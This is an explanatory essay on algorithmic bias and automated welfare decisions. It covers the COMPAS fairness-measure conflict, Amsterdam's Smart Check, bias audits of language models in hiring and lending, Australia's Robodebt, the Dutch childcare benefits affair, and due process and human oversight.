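Records can also mislead because of how an agency collected them. Suppose the imaginary office investigated a random 30% of its immigrant claimants and a random 10% of its other claimants, and found overpayments in 2% of the investigated files in each group. It would then have recorded overpayments for 0.6% of all immigrant claimants and 0.2% of all other claimants. If developers treat everybody without a recorded overpayment as honest, their model will rate immigrants as three times as risky. They could avoid this error here by training only on the investigated files,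 because the office chose people at random, but fraud investigators usually choose people they already suspect.

Amsterdam trained Smart Check, its welfare fraud algorithm, on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries, but more than half of the training files were labelled "investigation worthy", according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that staff had to interpret the label subjectively. The files were therefore unrepresentative of ordinary applicants, and the model could learn any prejudice in the labels.

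### Patrols and arrests

A feedback loop arises when a system's decisions determine which records developers use to train or update it. For example, suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but police made 60 arrests in the first and 40 in the second last year because they patrolled the first more. Software that divides 100 patrols in proportion to past arrests will send 60 to the first district and 40 to the second. If each patrol makes one arrest, the new figures are again 60 and 40, so the forecast looks perfect and the police never discover that the districts are alike. If the software instead sends 80 patrols to the district with more arrests and 20 to the other, the gap in arrests grows from 20 to 60 even though the amount of dealing hasn't changed.

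In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published predictive policing algorithm to drug offences that police had recorded in Oakland, California. It would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although survey data suggested that both groups used drugs about equally. When the researchers assumed that the extra patrols would find extra offences and added these to the data, the predictions concentrated further on the same places. The study was a simulation, and surveys of drug use don't measure street dealing, which patrols are more likely to see.

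This feedback loop is most dangerous for offences that police find only by looking for them. Burglary victims call the police, so burglary figures depend less on where officers patrol. Welfare fraud is more like drug dealing, because investigators usually have to look for it. Checking some files at random weakens the loop because investigators learn how often the software is wrong about people it would not have flagged.

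### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that the COMPAS score, which estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as White people to have a low-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same for both groups, because about the same proportion of high-risk defendants reoffended in each.

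Both sides were right about the data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classification:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are right, and TPR (true positive rate) is the share of true cases that the tool catches. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ. In the following example, the tool catches 60% of reoffenders in each group, and 60% of its flags in each group are right.

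| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Northpointe could call this tool fair because 60% of flags are correct in each group, while ProPublica could call it unfair because a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in Group A. Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, covered 3,696 Black defendants, 51% of whom reoffended within two years, and 2,454 White defendants, 39% of whom did. If PPV and TPR were equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of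 the Black defendants who reoffended.

Developers can equalise the false positive rates if they accept a difference between the groups on another measure. To lower Group A's rate to 17% while keeping 60% of flags correct, they would have to catch only 26% of its reoffenders instead of 60%. Alternatively, they could let flags be correct more often in one group than in the other. If the tool caught 60% of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 17% of non-reoffenders in both groups, 78% of flags would be correct in Group A and 60% in Group B. Chouldechova thinks this second option may sometimes be the best, and developers could do this by setting a separate threshold for each group. But two defendants with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race, so reducing the disparate impact would introduce direct discrimination.

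The identity applies to judges who sort defendants into high and low risk too, so replacing the software with a person doesn't remove the conflict. The identity also means that unequal false positive rates alone don't prove that a tool treats similar defendants differently.

The gap doesn't have to be large. If 90% of flags were right instead of 60%, the false positive rates would be 6.7% for Group A and 2.9% for Group B. Group A's rate would still be 2.3 times Group B's, but the gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to about four.

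Whether the gap is acceptable depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If a flag added 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in Group A would serve 2.7 months more on average than those in Group B. If it instead led to a place in a support programme, non-reoffenders in Group A would get more help on average. Chouldechova notes that federal probation officers use a different risk score for this kind of purpose.

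Critics also question the base rates, which count only recorded reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 60% of each group in the example really reoffend, but police detect five in six reoffenders in Group A and only half in Group B, the recorded rates will be the 50% and 30% in the table. Someone who treats this gap as a real difference in reoffending would be using the effects of unequal policing to justify flagging the groups at different rates.

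This objection is serious, but we can't tell from it how much of the gap in Broward County came from policing. That share probably varies by offence, as detection does. Some of the gap may also be real but have unjust causes, such as poverty or exclusion from work. Better records wouldn't remove that part, and officials would have to decide whether to treat people more harshly because they belong to a group with fewer opportunities. Hilde Weerts similarly argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that the only way to prevent discrimination is to address its deeper causes.

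### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits affair came to light, and city officials were determined not to build another discriminatory system. Smart Check was supposed to take over from caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to send for investigation. Investigators could request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

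The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each variable affects a score. It used 15 variables, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte, among others, and tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version:

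| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows that flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. COMPAS showed the same kind of conflict between measures. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, at least according to the city's labels.

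Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The developers then reweighted the training data. Among files labelled "investigation worthy", they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other files, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so the new model was less likely to rely on variables that stood in for nationality.

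In further tests, the two groups had almost equal shares of wrong flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying files worth checking, according to the city. But the gap in the proportion of flags that were wrong grew, as did the disadvantage to full-time parents, which the city had not tried to correct. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of subgroups such as migrant women.

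In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a live pilot. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Applicants with Dutch nationality were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

Lighthouse Reports could not establish the cause. Half of the cases in the unrepresentative training files deserved investigation, so a threshold suited to them is too low for ordinary applicants. This can explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the direction of its bias reversed. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, since 1,600 applications leave few wrong flags in each group, or the new applicants may have differed from earlier ones. Whatever the cause, tests on old data had failed to predict how the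 model would treat new applicants.

The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he could hardly have justified continuing with a biased system. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public Dutch database, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still includes the conclusion from earlier tests that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

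Amsterdam had also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few agencies do. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The first model had the opposite biases, although its training data came from the city's own investigations. A model's bias can therefore differ from that of the people whose work it replaces. When the city cancelled the pilot, it went back to the caseworkers and their bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this was also a choice, and one the city had not examined as carefully.

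That is a fair criticism, but the city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had raised a different one. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Spreading wrong flags equally across groups would not have answered this objection, because a model that does so can still cause far too many needless investigations.

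### Tests of language models

Researchers usually test language models for bias by giving them two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This tests for direct discrimination, because the qualifications are the same. Economists have long tested employers the same way. In one large experiment, major American companies contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than those with White names.

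In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied that experiment's design with 14 language models. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs, answering "yes" or "no" separately on whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas most later models favoured women, one by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender.

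Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models first overcorrected the bias and then moved towards neutrality. The timing fits this explanation, but only one model in the study was from 2023, and the researchers did not examine how any of the models had been trained.

A second study found even less difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or ranked applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups showed a significant difference. In hiring, the gap in acceptances between Black and White names was 0.2 points. Position in the list affected results about as much as any name, or more. Candidates listed first gained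 about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four.

Names are a weak signal of ethnicity, however, and the lending and medical rankings were not precise enough to rule out small penalties. In the simplest tests, where four candidates differed only in name, the models always ranked them equal and usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on candidates with different qualifications, which hid the purpose of the test much better.

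In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, which would be roughly $600 to $1,700 on a $60,000 salary. The male versions also used words like "decisive", while the female versions used words like "empathetic". Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic hiring details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions to avoid bias.

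The largest gaps appear in lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model assessed every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered versions. Two other models showed smaller but frequent gaps, and Mistral-7B showed almost none.

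Even Mistral-7B, when it refused both versions of an application, gave more reasons for refusing the one where the neighbourhood was not mostly White. This could leave those applicants with more problems to address before applying again. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help, and across the models the anti-bias instructions widened the gap in how often they gave the vague reason "Other".

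These percentages don't describe mortgage lending in general, because lenders had already refused every application in the sample and the prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a lender need not do. But Gao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B in their hiring study, where it favoured Black names more than any other model did. The same model can therefore favour minority applicants in one task and disadvantage them in another, so a bank can infer little from a good result in a hiring test about how a model will treat mortgage applicants.

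Audits that compare identical applications under different names also miss most kinds of disparate impact. Suppose a model marks down every applicant with a two-year gap in employment. Two identical résumés with such a gap will get the same low score whether the name is Emily or Ryan, but if more women than men have taken time off to raise children, the rule will exclude more women. To find that effect, an auditor needs the model's decisions on a real pool of applicants. Lawsuits may produce such evidence. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large American companies use, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

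## Why errors fall hardest on people with little power to contest them

Even if Amsterdam had succeeded in making Smart Check wrongly flag the same share of every group, everyone it wrongly flagged would still have been applying for welfare, because it scored nobody else. Discrimination concerns how a system treats the groups it is used on, but poor people can also be harmed because governments use such systems mainly on them, because an error does them more harm, or because they can't get it reversed.

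Suppose two offices use fraud software that wrongly flags 5% of honest people, and each sends 500 honest people a demand for €2,000. One office checks business owners' tax returns, and 400 of the 500 have an accountant who gets the demand withdrawn. The other checks benefit claims, and only 100 of the 500 get the demand withdrawn. The error rates are equal, but 100 business owners and 400 claimants pay money they don't owe. The payment also harms claimants more, because they may need the money for rent.

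Using such a system on poor people isn't unjust in itself, since an agency can look for errors in benefit claims only among people who claim benefits. The charge of injustice is stronger if a government accepts methods for use on benefit claimants that it would never use on taxpayers who owe similar amounts.

### Eubanks and Alston

The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the best-known case for this concern in *Automating Inequality* (2018). She studied automated welfare eligibility in Indiana, a system in Los Angeles that ranks homeless people for housing, and the child-protection score in Allegheny County. She calls such systems a "digital poorhouse", after the institutions where American counties once housed people who asked for relief. She argues that they continue the practice of monitoring poor people and discouraging them from seeking help.

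Indiana signed a contract with IBM in 2006, and call centres and online forms replaced caseworkers who knew particular families. A missing document or a missed call could count as "failure to cooperate" and end a benefit. Eubanks reports that the state denied more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the three years before. One woman, Omega Young, lost her benefits after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer, and her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

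We can't tell from the number of denials how many were wrong, and some of the trouble in Indiana came from lost papers and poorly trained staff. Eubanks's point about Allegheny County is more about data. The county's score draws on records of public services, which would include a family's visits to a public clinic but not to a private therapist. Even an accurate model would therefore have more data on a poor family's problems than on a wealthier family's.

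Alston (2019), in *Extreme poverty and human rights*, credits Eubanks with pioneering work and extends the argument to many countries. He observes that governments present digital welfare as a neutral improvement in service, but that it has often come with deep budget cuts, narrower eligibility and stronger sanctions. He thinks governments can do this because many welfare recipients have little power. He argues that if officials first tried the same intrusive conditions on better-off people, those people would never accept them. He also found that governments frequently overstate the scale of welfare fraud.

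Some of his examples are plain administrative failures. In Ontario, the auditor-general reported 1,132 cases of error in eligibility and payments, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. Sweden had to roll back a system for communicating with jobseekers in 2018 because up to 15% of its decisions were probably incorrect.

Alston relied on his country visits, meetings with experts and about 60 submissions from 34 countries. This kind of evidence tends to reveal failures more than systems that work well. It also can't show that software caused the cuts, since a government might have made them anyway. He accepts that digital technology could greatly improve the lives of poorer people if governments designed it for that purpose. Cases that official inquiries have examined in detail can help show what the technology adds to a harsh policy.

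### Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning or predictions. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

By law, a benefit depended on what the recipient earned in each fortnight. The tax office knew only what employers had reported, often as one figure for a whole year. If this didn't match what a recipient had declared, the Department of Human Services told her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the employment period. It then recalculated her benefit for every fortnight and raised a debt.

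Here is an example with simplified benefit rules. A woman works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each, then stops to study and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Recipients may earn $150 a fortnight without losing anything, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

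| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Earnings above the limit | $0 | $850 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $175 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to $5,525. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to almost $6,100, although the woman owes nothing. Deanna Amato, who took the government to court in 2019, was in a similar position. She had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit, and the department averaged her earnings over the whole year.

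Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Commission and reports in an Austaxpolicy article that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% on youth payments and around 5% on unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. Among those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

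For years before Robodebt, a mismatch between the department's records and the tax office's only led to an inquiry. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient first and asking the employer for details if that didn't settle the matter. Under Robodebt, the mismatch counted as proof of a debt unless the recipient could show otherwise.

This reversed the burden of proof, so recipients would lose if evidence was missing. They had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department had the power to demand these documents itself, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

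Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so the department could have foreseen that it would use averaging on most people. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, puts the number of victims at about 433,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts it at more than 500,000. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a federal judge approved another $475 million for about 125,000 people,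 an average of $3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned to pay this compensation before the end of 2026.

Refunds cannot make up for all the harm. SBS News reports that people went without food and that some died by suicide as a result of the scheme. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, but it has cost more than $2.4 billion.

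Software errors caused some of this. The system sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, or counted a job twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. But it would have raised unlawful debts even if the software had worked perfectly. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff relied on the same tax data if a recipient didn't respond.

The averaging rule was a policy choice that managers and lawyers had reason to doubt. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that it might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the following year didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method for calculating payments would not change. The Commission called the result "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

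Automation extended this policy to far more people, as the department went from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week. This was possible because the department had largely removed the officers who might have asked a student when her course began. The savings depended on removing them, so this was a decision about staff as much as about technology.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

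In the Netherlands, about 583,000 households were receiving an allowance towards the cost of formal childcare when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, investigated how the tax authority used applicants' nationality. The tax authority scored applications with a "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes as a system for estimating the risk that an application was inaccurate. The model used machine learning, unlike Robodebt. Officials examined high-scoring applications by hand, but the model's output didn't show why a particular family had been picked.

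One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and Amnesty's researchers concluded that the model gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores (Dutch News, 2021). The tax authority stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018, but it still held data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people that it should have deleted in 2014, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed fines of €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

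According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, people of foreign descent had 5.74 times the odds of being selected by the model in 2018 that other recipients had. At that ratio, if the model selected 1% of the others, it would select about 5.5% of people of foreign descent. The largest gap in Equinet's figures, an odds ratio of 16.1 in 2014, came from CAF, a team of human investigators who looked for organised fraud around childcare agencies. The figures don't show how much of the model's gap came from the nationality variable, because the groups may have differed in other ways that affected the score.

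An investigation could ruin a family because of how the tax authority calculated debts. Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year, the state pays €12,000, and the parents can prove they paid only €2,500 of the remaining €3,000. A proportionate rule would reduce the allowance to 80% of the €14,500 actually paid, and the parents would return €400. The authority instead reclaimed the entire €12,000. It also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it judged guilty of "intent or gross negligence", another label it gave disproportionately to people of foreign descent.

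Parents who appealed usually lost. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, allowed officials to reclaim childcare benefits in full. Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the data protection authority, later said that the court's rulings were "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials, lawmakers and judges all shared the blame, and the government resigned a month later.

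The model helped determine which families suffered, and the law, as officials and courts interpreted it, determined how severely they were harmed. If the tax authority had chosen families at random but kept the rule that they repay the whole sum, fewer of its victims would have been immigrants, but it would still have ruined families over small discrepancies. If it had kept the biased model but applied a proportionate rule, immigrant parents would still have faced unfair suspicion and more paperwork, but the family above would have owed only €400.

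By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on the whole recovery operation, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of government answers to parliament. Victims receive at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. Many victims say this doesn't cover their losses, and more than 20,000 had applied for additional damages by June 2026.

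The Netherlands is still arguing about such models. In 2024 the data protection authority warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that little had improved since the parliamentary inquiry (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*, 2026).

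### Missing payslips and missing letters

A newer dispute about the compensation concerns the burden of proof. One ground for recognising a parent as a victim is that the tax authority stopped her allowance without assessing her case individually. Years later, officials often couldn't show that anyone had written to the parent before the allowance was stopped, and this could count in her favour. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation.

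The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, rejected this in a July letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). As an official in 2017, Palmen had written an internal memo warning that the agency had treated parents unlawfully. She now argues that mailing records prove only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered. But she also says she can't tell how many parents qualified because of a missing letter. To find out, officials would have to reassess everyone, which she refuses to do because it would cause delay and distress.

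If *NRC* is right, the mistaken payments total at least €600 million and went to almost half of all recognised victims. That is expensive, but when a government can't find its own letters, it has to decide whether it or the recipient should bear the consequences, and either choice produces errors. Under Robodebt, a recipient without old payslips could owe thousands of dollars, while in the Dutch scheme the treasury pays when the agency's files are incomplete.

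There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the agency: it chooses which records to keep, it can demand documents from employers, and it can absorb a loss that would bankrupt a family. These reasons are strongest for decisions to take money from someone and weaker for decisions to pay €30,000 or more. For large additional damages, the Dutch government asks parents to show that the affair caused their loss.

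### Serbia's Social Card

Caseworkers can sometimes fill gaps in the records by visiting people. Serbia limited this practice in 2022, when it introduced its Social Card registry, a database for social assistance. Frota, drawing on research by Amnesty International, reports that the registry excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people. Roma and people with disabilities were overrepresented among them.

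Many of the errors came from old or misclassified data. The registry listed cars that people had long since sold for scrap. It treated the little money people made from collecting recyclable waste as earnings, and counted a donation for a funeral as income. A social worker could have noticed these errors during a home visit, but the new system restricted social workers' discretion to make such checks.

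Amnesty's findings support the claim that a person can correct an automated error, at least if she is free to collect facts that the database lacks. They don't show how many mistakes the visits used to prevent. Visits are also intrusive, and a prejudiced social worker may misjudge what she sees.

Some evidence from Ontario suggests that caseworkers do notice errors. Alston cites research in which they resorted to subterfuge to make the new software treat people fairly. This presumably helped those claimants, but claimants shouldn't have to depend on a caseworker who is willing to get around the software. If the caseworkers hid their corrections, managers would also have found it harder to see what was wrong with the system.

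### Why appeals correct few errors

If caseworkers don't catch a mistake, the person affected has to appeal, which she can do only if she knows about the decision. Under Robodebt, the Australian department sent letters to old addresses, and many people first heard of their debts from debt collectors. The Dutch government didn't tell residents that it had scored them with SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a court stopped in 2020. Even people who receive a letter may not learn enough from it to appeal. Robodebt notices didn't explain the calculation, so a recipient couldn't see that the department had averaged her earnings.

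An appeal also takes time, which may be worth more than the appeal would save. Suppose someone is wrongly billed $400 and thinks she has an even chance of winning an appeal, which would save her $200 on average. If it takes 15 hours that she could spend earning $20 an hour, she loses $300 in wages and is better off paying. If 100,000 people are in the same position, the agency collects $40 million that nobody owes, and managers might take the lack of appeals as evidence that the debts are correct.

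Free legal help would lower the cost to claimants, and the Royal Commission recommended that the government take account of this work when it funds legal aid. Claimants can also need help for reasons other than cost. Groups in Britain told Alston that online benefit portals could confuse claimants and obscure the legal decisions they might want to challenge. Some Australian recipients didn't want to ask former employers for payslips because they were embarrassed to admit they had received benefits.

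Few patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of American public insurance for older people, appeal when an insurer refuses to approve treatment, even though appeals often succeed. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. About 300,000 refusals were therefore fully or partly reversed, while 2.8 million went unchallenged. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the unchallenged refusals may have been wrong less often. But if only a fifth of them were wrong, about 565,000 errors went uncorrected, far more than the appeals put right. These figures include decisions by people as well as by software.

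In the Dutch compensation scheme, officials have recognised far more parents through automatic review than through appeals. Every parent who registers gets a quick first check and then a full assessment, without having to ask for it. At the full assessment, officials recognised 14,805 parents whom they had rejected at the first check. Almost 14,000 parents lodged objections after the full assessment, and by March 2026 these had led officials to recognise only 92 more.

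This comparison exaggerates the difference. Two rounds of checks had already removed many errors before anyone objected, and 8,703 objections were still open at the end of 2025. The figure of 92 also excludes other parents who won a larger payment or reached a settlement. Even so, the automatic second review helped thousands of people who might never have appealed.

Appeals are also weak because an agency can correct one case and keep the rule that caused the error. Australian recipients could take their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. It didn't appeal these decisions, though an appeal might have produced a ruling with wider effect, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level. Terry Carney, a law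 professor and former tribunal member, had to draw attention to the legal problem in an article.

The department did something similar when Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers told the department that averaging had no legal basis in her case. It recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the proceedings, rather than defend the method and risk a public defeat. Averaging continued until the Amato case later that year.

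### Technological due process

The American law professor Danielle Citron analysed this kind of problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008), long before Robodebt. The US Constitution requires due process before the state takes away a benefit someone is entitled to, which usually includes notice and a chance to be heard. To decide how much process is due, courts weigh what the person could lose, how likely an error is and how much a further safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

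Citron argues that automation can defeat these protections. A notice is of little use if the agency can't reconstruct why the software refused a claim, and a hearing doesn't help much if the official assumes the computer is right. Software can also change the rules without public debate. American agencies must normally announce new rules and invite comments, but programmers may alter a rule by accident when they translate it into code. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

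She proposes that such systems keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency can include them in the notice. Officials who conduct hearings should learn how computer systems fail, and explain in writing how much they relied on the software's output. Agencies should publish the code, test it thoroughly, and avoid automating decisions that require judgement under an open-ended standard.

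Citron also objects to how courts weigh costs. An expert who examines the software might cost $20,000 when the claimant's benefit is worth $2,000, so a court that looks only at that one claim would refuse to pay for the expert. But if the expert finds a fault that affects 5,000 people, the cost is $4 per person.

An audit trail would have helped in Australia, because recipients would have seen at once that the department had invented earnings for months when they had none. If the department had published the rule in advance, lawyers could have pointed out that it was illegal. The Royal Commission made similar recommendations, calling for plain explanations of automated decisions, a clear route to review, public access to the business rules and algorithms, and publication of significant tribunal decisions. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government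 accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditor for automated decisions.

Better procedure would have helped the Dutch parents much less. Many knew that the tax authority wanted the whole allowance back, and some argued their case before the highest administrative court. They lost because the judges thought the law required full repayment. A claimant can use a hearing to show that an agency has broken a rule, but usually not to change one that is too harsh. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney similarly argues that the Australian reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such disasters.

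### Whether manual offices do better

A defender of automation could reply that offices without it also fail poor people. Frota acknowledges that digital systems can correct bureaucracies' bias towards people who read well and have connections. In the Dutch affair, human investigators had the most unequal selection figures, and human judges upheld the debts for years.

The Dutch recovery operation also supports this reply. It has caseworkers, a large budget and a mandate to help, yet it wrongly turned away thousands of parents at the first check. By the end of 2025, courts had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the financial penalties for lateness no longer worked as an incentive. According to Palmen's letter, clearing the queue for one of the routes to additional damages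 would have taken another ten to twenty years.

There is little reason to expect that going back to paper would keep poor people safe. But manual work did happen to limit how quickly officials could apply a bad rule. At 20,000 reviews a year, the Australian department would have needed more than 40 years to get through the 866,857 mismatches it planned to pursue for just three financial years. It had therefore concentrated on the largest and most likely overpayments.

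The same slowness harms people who are waiting for money, and automation can help them. Frota suggests using the software to find people the system has wrongly excluded, instead of looking for fraud. An agency that matches tax and benefit records could write to households that seem entitled to an allowance they have never claimed. If the match is wrong, the household has wasted an hour on a form but doesn't need to appeal to get its rent money back.

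## Forms of human oversight and the laws that require them

A caseworker hardly needs to check every letter inviting a household to claim an allowance, but most people would want her to check a benefit suspension that could lead to a family losing its home. Lawmakers have tried to require more human oversight for decisions that could do more harm, but they use the term "human oversight" for arrangements that have little in common.

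### In, on and over the loop

Oversight can happen before an agency starts using a system, during a decision, or after a complaint. It can cover one case or the whole system. The person responsible for oversight may have the power to approve or override a decision, or to stop or redesign the system. In Australia, a tribunal member could override a Robodebt demand after a complaint but couldn't stop the department from averaging other people's income. In Amsterdam, the official responsible for social affairs stopped Smart Check for everyone without ruling on individual applications.

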